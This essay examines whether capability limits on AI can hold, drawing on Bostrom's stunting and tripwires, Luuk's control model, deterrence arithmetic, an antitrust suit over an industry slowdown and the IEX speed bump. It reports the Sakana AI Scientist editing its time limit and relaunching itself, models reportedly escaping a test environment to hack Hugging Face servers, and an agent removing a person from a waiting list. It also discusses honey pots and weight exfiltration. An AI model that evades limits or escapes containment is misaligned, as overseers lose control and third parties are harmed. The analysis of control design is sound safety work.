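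In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, Bostrom claims that an agent would place a very high value on improving its own mind if its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. But a system could have other goals, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of one that aims to use as few resources as possible, or even to be as unintelligent as possible. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes AI as a collection of services for particular tasks, in which new abilities don't require any system to modify itself.

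A bounded goal doesn't fully solve the problem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that even harmless goals may have harmful side effects when a system pursues them. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that a robot that has to clean one room could keep using resources indefinitely to check for the last speck of dust. The designer has to bound the effort as well as the task, for example by letting the robot stop when it is 99% sure the room is clean.

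Gallow disputes the thesis more directly in *Instrumental Convergence?*. He uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would do, and concludes that it is no more likely than not to choose to improve its own mind or acquire resources. But the usual argument is that self-improvement helps an agent pursue its goals later, and testing that argument requires a model that includes such preparatory actions. Developers also train systems to finish long, difficult tasks, where extra time and memory help, rather than selecting goals at random.

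Salib accepts most of the standard argument but applies it to AIs themselves. If people have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals may differ from theirs, an AI has the same reason to fear its own improved successor. Its behaviour would depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise this danger, and to ensure that the improved version keeps its goals. Salib thinks human-level intelligence is enough for the second but not the third, so he predicts that progress would pause around human level if AIs could decide. People also see the danger, but competition leads them to build stronger systems anyway. Salib replies that AIs could cooperate with one another more easily than people can.

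His argument applies best to limits that a system can remove only by retraining or redesigning itself. It applies much less to limits on time, memory or the number of copies, because a system given twice as much time still has the same weights and the same goals. Most of the hardware limits in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's specification are of this second type.

### Bostrom on stunting

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this approach "stunting". *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) quotes his definition, which covers constraints on a system's cognitive capabilities or on "its ability to affect key internal processes". John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's chapter, published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, lists slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples.

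Bostrom argues that if designers limit the system too much, it is just another piece of dumb software, but if they limit it too little, it may be able to overcome its limits. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* agrees that slower processors and less memory are an obvious remedy, but objects that nobody knows where "above human level" ends and dangerous superintelligence begins.

Models that nobody regards as superintelligent now do a great deal of valuable work, so a system can be useful even if it falls well short of superintelligence. That makes one side of Bostrom's dilemma less troublesome, but the other is as difficult as ever. Designers can find out by experiment whether a system is useful, but nobody wants to run the experiment that would show how capable a system must be to become dangerous. The dilemma doesn't rule out a level of capability that is both useful and safe, but designers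 would have trouble knowing they had found it.

Restricting data has the same problem. Bostrom warns that a very intelligent system could infer a lot from apparently narrow material, such as facts about peptide chemistry, or work things out with no data at all. The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* were far from superintelligent, but they could still use the missing facts once somebody put them in the prompt.

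Designers can supplement stunting with tripwires, which are tests that shut the project down if they detect a warning sign, such as an attempt to escape, a sudden gain in ability, or a suspicious change inside the system. Bostrom thought tripwires were useful during development, but he expected developers to lose patience with one that kept interrupting their work.

### The research agent that extended its time limit

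In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a program that uses language models to do research, including writing and running its own experiments. Some of these experiments ran past a time limit, and the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added an instruction that made the script launch itself repeatedly. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* quotes Sakana's account of both incidents.

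The case is weak evidence for Omohundro's argument. The timer in Sakana's screenshot appears to belong to the experiment's own code, which the program was supposed to edit, and not to the software that supervised it. Nothing in the published instructions marked the timer as off limits. A programmer who got a timeout error might well have done the same. The change can be explained without a long-term goal, since a system that has learned to get code working will change whatever stops the code from working.

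That simpler explanation is hardly more reassuring for someone building a limit. The limit failed because the system could edit it and because it kept the system from finishing its task. Both conditions are common in today's software agents.

In a later case, much more serious than editing a timer, unreleased AI models broke out of their testing environment and hacked the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026). This is good evidence for the third premise, that a system may be able to defeat its limits. It doesn't establish why the models did it, and a model that is merely persistent at an assigned task could do as much damage as one trying to acquire resources for later use.

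### Putting the limit out of the system's reach

The best countermeasure, which follows from the Sakana case, is a supervising program on a separate machine that starts the experiment, keeps the time and cuts off the power or the connection when the time is up. The system's account should have no permission to change that program, start other jobs or buy computing power. A payment system that blocks an AGI's orders for computing power is easier to check than a rule inside the AGI, although Trazzi and Yampolskiy assumed that software would stop their AGI from making such purchases.

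The designer can leave a second timer, which enforces nothing, in the experiment's code. If the system edits it, the supervisors learn that the system gets around limits when it can. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, calls such bait a "honey pot". This test is informative only if the instructions clearly forbid changing the timer, and Sakana's instructions apparently did not.

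Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a general case for limiting permissions. He scores intelligence (*I*), relevant knowledge (*K*) and control (*C*), meaning the actions open to a system, from 0 to 1, and describes its impact on the world as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The equation's terms represent discoveries the system makes, procedures it already knows, and the direct effect of the power it holds. If all three scores are 0.8, the total is 1.95. Halving intelligence lowers the total by 13%, while halving control lowers it by 50%, because control appears in every term. This result depends on the form of the equation, which Luuk supports with historical examples and plausible assumptions but not measurements.

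In his simulations, an agent looks for improvements by testing one idea at a time. With probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive. Its chance of picking a productive idea is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. If a tenth of the ideas are productive, an agent with *β* = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with *β* = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first improves about 4.8 times as fast. However rare productive ideas become, it can't improve more than 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as fast.

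Luuk then made 10 of the 100 possible improvements wait for authorisation. In a purely digital setting, the smarter agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because adding the same delay to both agents' totals shrinks the ratio between them. If one agent needs 90 days of work and another needs 10, a 20-day wait for approval changes the totals to 110 and 30, and the ratio drops from 9 to 3.7.

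These results depend on the assumption that no agent can forge an approval, persuade an official or find a quicker test, which favours the limits. The simulation shows how much an unavoidable approval slows a capable system, but doesn't measure how often systems could get around one. Luuk acknowledges that protection is weaker in purely digital domains, where trial and error is fast, and so suggests requiring physical steps.

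A designer can also try to remove the system's reason for defeating the limit. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to receive secret numbers, called reward tokens, which its owners store securely and hand over one at a time. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives it 99% of what is left, and so on. Bostrom assumes that the AI always expects at least a 2% risk of losing the next token if it misbehaves, and less than 1% if it cooperates.

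Suppose each token has a fixed value, with the first worth 0.99 and all the later ones together worth 0.01. Cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the first token, while misbehaving is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702. Even a takeover that guaranteed every later token would add only 0.01, for a total of 0.9802. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if it offers more than a 1% chance of the later tokens.

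Bostrom had doubts about the scheme, partly because the AI might distrust the people who hold the tokens and take dangerous precautions against their mistakes. More immediately, developers can't write a goal like this into a language model. They can only reward behaviour in training and hope the model learns what they intended. An easier step in the same direction is to make honest failure acceptable. If a system gets as much reward for reporting that it ran out of time as for finishing late, it has less reason to tamper with the clock.

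### Rivals who build without the limit

None of these measures affects a developer who never adopts the limit. *Superintelligence 13* compares limiting an AI's capabilities to slowing down research, because it may help for a while but the limited system will be overtaken as soon as somebody else is less careful. It adds that this may be too gloomy, since a controlled AI could be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one, or could help people reach a more stable situation.

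In an online discussion of the 2018 paper, a reader objected that the limits seemed to work only if everybody adopted them, while each laboratory had a selfish reason to make its AI a little smarter than the others. Trazzi replied that he saw the design as a way to contain an AI during safety testing, and that if laboratories skipped the testing in their hurry, that was a different problem. He also suggested that people could use several slightly subhuman AGIs to help design safer ones.

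His reply makes the proposal more realistic but much narrower. A laboratory can limit a system during its own tests without asking anyone else to do the same, but those tests give only partial evidence about how the system would behave without its limits, particularly if the worry is that it will behave well until it is strong enough not to. Competition also still determines how long the testing lasts, because a laboratory that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut the tests short, which is the impatience Bostrom predicted.

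### What it takes to make rivals comply

An agreed limit needs enforcement. If a developer gains *G* by secretly breaking it, inspectors catch a violation with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*, then complying is more profitable when

*p* × *F* > *G*

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than $2 billion |
| 20% | More than $5 billion |
| 10% | More than $10 billion |
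| 1% | More than $100 billion |

A developer can't pay a fine larger than what it has, so if the company in this example is worth $5 billion, no fine will deter it when the chance of detection is below 20%. The penalty then has to include something else, such as prison for executives or the loss of the company's chips.

Shorter training runs are also harder to deter. Suppose that inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering a secret run in each month that it lasts. They would catch a twelve-month run 46% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>), but a three-month run only 14% of the time. With a penalty of $3 billion and a gain of $1 billion, the developer breaks even at a 33% chance of being caught, so it would expect to profit only from the shorter run. Better algorithms shorten the run, so they weaken deterrence as well as the cap itself.

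The gain, *G*, is the hardest quantity to handle. A developer that expects the first superintelligence to bring it most of the world economy, or a government that expects military dominance, may put *G* so high that no penalty is large enough to deter it. Fear can also raise *G*, because a developer that believes its rivals are cheating will count avoiding the loss from falling behind as part of the gain from cheating. Enforcers can do more about *p*, and they can also try to stop a violation before it gives the cheat any gain or lead.

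Human-level limits of the kind in the 2018 paper are particularly hard to enforce. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but can't see from outside how much working memory a rival's program has or whether it is prone to the planning fallacy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about reassuring countries that a rival won't use powerful AI to overwhelm them, discusses hardware that could enforce limits on what AI systems running on it can do. This hardware may take several years to develop. Even with it, an AI with no obviously threatening abilities could still contribute to research that produces a weapon.

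### The antitrust suit over slowing down

The leading American developers have said that competition discourages restraint. In July 2026, senior employees of several of them signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

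Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements among competitors, and that subscriptions are worth less when companies agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. They object to the companies' choice to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down.

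The court has not decided whether there was an illegal agreement. In November, a judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The public statements of support are not a binding deal, and none of them set a measurable cap.

Even so, the suit shows a real difficulty with any limit that competitors agree on together. The plaintiffs would allow each company to restrain itself, but a company that does so alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. A shared limit removes that disadvantage because it applies to all the companies, which is also why it looks to a customer like a deal to sell an inferior product. Subscribers lose something they pay for, while any safety benefit goes to everybody.

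A government could avoid this problem by imposing the limit itself or by allowing the companies to discuss it. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. According to Tom's Hardware, the Trump administration rejected the idea, and the president called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The state newspaper China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". An American waiver would reduce the legal risk of talks among American companies, but the compliance condition would still have to hold for Chinese developers.

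### Users who want the full product

A user's ability to remove a limit depends mainly on who runs the model. If the developer runs it on its own servers, users can look for wording that gets past the limit, split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless, or switch to another provider. They can also open more accounts. If each account is limited to 100 requests a day, someone with ten accounts can make 1,000, unless the developer checks identities.

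Users can also go to court. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed part of a case against Anthropic to proceed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. Two subscribers complain that Anthropic advertised its more expensive plans as providing five or 20 times more usage than a cheaper one, when those multiples applied only to each five-hour session and not to the weekly caps. Anthropic says reasonable customers would understand the claim to refer to sessions. The dispute is about advertising, not whether a company may limit its product, and these caps ration computing power rather than make the model safer. But a safety limit that takes something away from paying customers could meet the same complaint if the company doesn't describe it clearly before they pay.

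Once users have a model's weights, the developer can't stop them from removing a limit. In the experiments on removed abilities, retraining restored them for less than the price of a good pair of shoes. A licence that forbids retraining may deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but hardly anyone else, because the developer can't see what people do on their own machines and the chance of detection is close to zero. If a limit has to hold, the most effective countermeasure is to keep the weights private. For weights that are already public, the developer can only make removal more expensive.

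### A speed limit that lasted

IEX, a stock exchange in New Jersey, has deliberately slowed its customers' orders for more than a decade. It sends every incoming order through a long coil of optical fibre, which together with the rest of the route delays it by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). CAIA's *Lewis’ Heroes Get an Exchange for Their Speed Bump* describes the original route, in which orders went to Secaucus, passed through a box containing 38 miles of fibre and continued to IEX's trading system in Weehawken. When IEX moved its main data centre in 2024, it lengthened the coil to 44 miles to keep the delay the same, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*. Light travels through fibre at about 204,000 kilometres per second, so it takes about 347 microseconds to cover 44 miles (71 kilometres).

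The delay gives IEX time to update its prices. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without the delay, and many of its customers leave "pegged" orders, whose price follows the wider market. Suppose an investor is offering 1,000 shares at the midpoint of the market price, and that midpoint jumps from $10.01 to $10.05. IEX needs, say, 200 microseconds to learn of the change and adjust the order. Without the delay, a trader with faster equipment could notice the change first and buy the shares at the old price, making $40 at the investor's expense. The coil holds up the trader's order by 350 microseconds, so the investor's price has already changed when it arrives.

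When IEX applied to become a full national exchange, its competitors Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS all opposed it, as Fortune (2016) reported. The US market regulator, the SEC, received 474 comments on the application and approved it on June 17, 2016. In a passage quoted by Themis Trading, the SEC accepted that the coil delays fast traders who want to take orders at out-of-date prices. Other trading venues must honour the best available price, and the SEC treated the delay as too small to let them ignore IEX's prices, as the National Law Review explains. By the following year, exchanges that had objected to IEX were planning delays of their own, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*.

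Three features help explain why this limit has lasted. IEX is the only operator, so a trader who wants to reach an order on IEX has to go through the coil. The delay comes from the time light takes to travel through the coil, which a faster computer can't shorten. Many participants also benefit from the delay. It gives investors who leave orders on IEX a reason to choose the exchange, so competition for their business supports the limit.

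Regulation also helps keep the delay in place. IEX could disconnect the coil in an afternoon, but an exchange has to state any delay in its rules and file them with the SEC, so it can't quietly change the delay for a favoured customer. Also, only traders who compete in microseconds lose anything from the delay. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to an expected signal, over 500 times as long as the coil holds up an order.

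In 2017, the SEC approved a two-year pilot of a different version at the Chicago Stock Exchange, a 350-microsecond delay that exempted some messages, including cancellations from a special class of trader with extra duties (Markets Media, *SEC Approves CSX Speed Bump*, 2017). Such an exemption may be justified, but it turns part of the limit into an advantage for whoever qualifies, and rivals will then fight over who does. An AI cap that exempted governments or a few trusted laboratories would invite the same fight. China Daily had already complained that the proposed slowdown was like a club whose rules were drafted before its guest list.

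### Which of these conditions an AI cap could meet

An AI cap can meet two of the three conditions, a single operator and participants who benefit, where many agents compete for the same thing. Tom's Hardware mentions an AI agent that removed another person from a waiting list to get its own user ahead. A restaurant or ticket seller, as the sole operator of its own list, could collect all the requests that arrive within a minute and process them in random order. No agent could gain by being faster, and ordinary customers would have a reason to prefer the site. The limit would be enforced by software rather than physically, so it would hold only as long as no agent could tamper with the site. The seller would still have to stop one user from sending a thousand agents, because the delay wouldn't limit how many requests each user could make.

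Businesses that use AI agents can also benefit from limiting them. A company may want to stop an agent from spending more than $500 without approval, just as it limits its staff. The company controls the payment system, and the limit protects its own money. Luuk's preference for limits on control therefore has a practical advantage that his equation leaves out, because the people who pay for a system often want to limit what it may do but seldom want it to reason badly.

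Physical enforcement is rarer, but a developer could use it to protect private weights. A model with two trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up a terabyte. If the only connection out of the building carried one megabit per second, a thief or the model itself would need 93 days to send out a full copy. The same connection could carry about 31,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token, which is enough for about 1,250 conversations at 25 tokens per second. Like the coil, the slow connection would hardly affect honest users. But a service with millions of customers would need a much faster connection, which would protect the weights less.

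| Limit | One operator | Physical enforcement | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order for requests on a booking site | Yes | No, but agents can't reach the site's software | Most customers |
| Spending limit on a company's agent | Yes | No, but a separate payment system enforces it | The company |
| Slow connection out of a data centre | Yes | Yes | The developer |
| Dangerous ability withheld by a hosted model | Yes | No | The public |
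| The same ability removed from public weights | No | No | The public |
| Worldwide cap on training compute | No, though a few companies make the chips | Partly, through chips and inspections | The public, and developers who fear a race |

A worldwide compute cap is the hardest to judge. It would need many governments to act as one operator, though control over chips gives it a partly physical basis that a promise about software lacks. The missing condition is a group that gains from the cap every day, as IEX's investors do from the coil. A developer held below the cap notices every product it can't sell, while people spared a catastrophe don't see the benefit. The most likely supporters are developers who would prefer to slow down if everybody did, and the July statement suggests there are some. Their support would last only as long as they believed the others were complying, so inspections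 would have to reassure them of that as well as detect violations.
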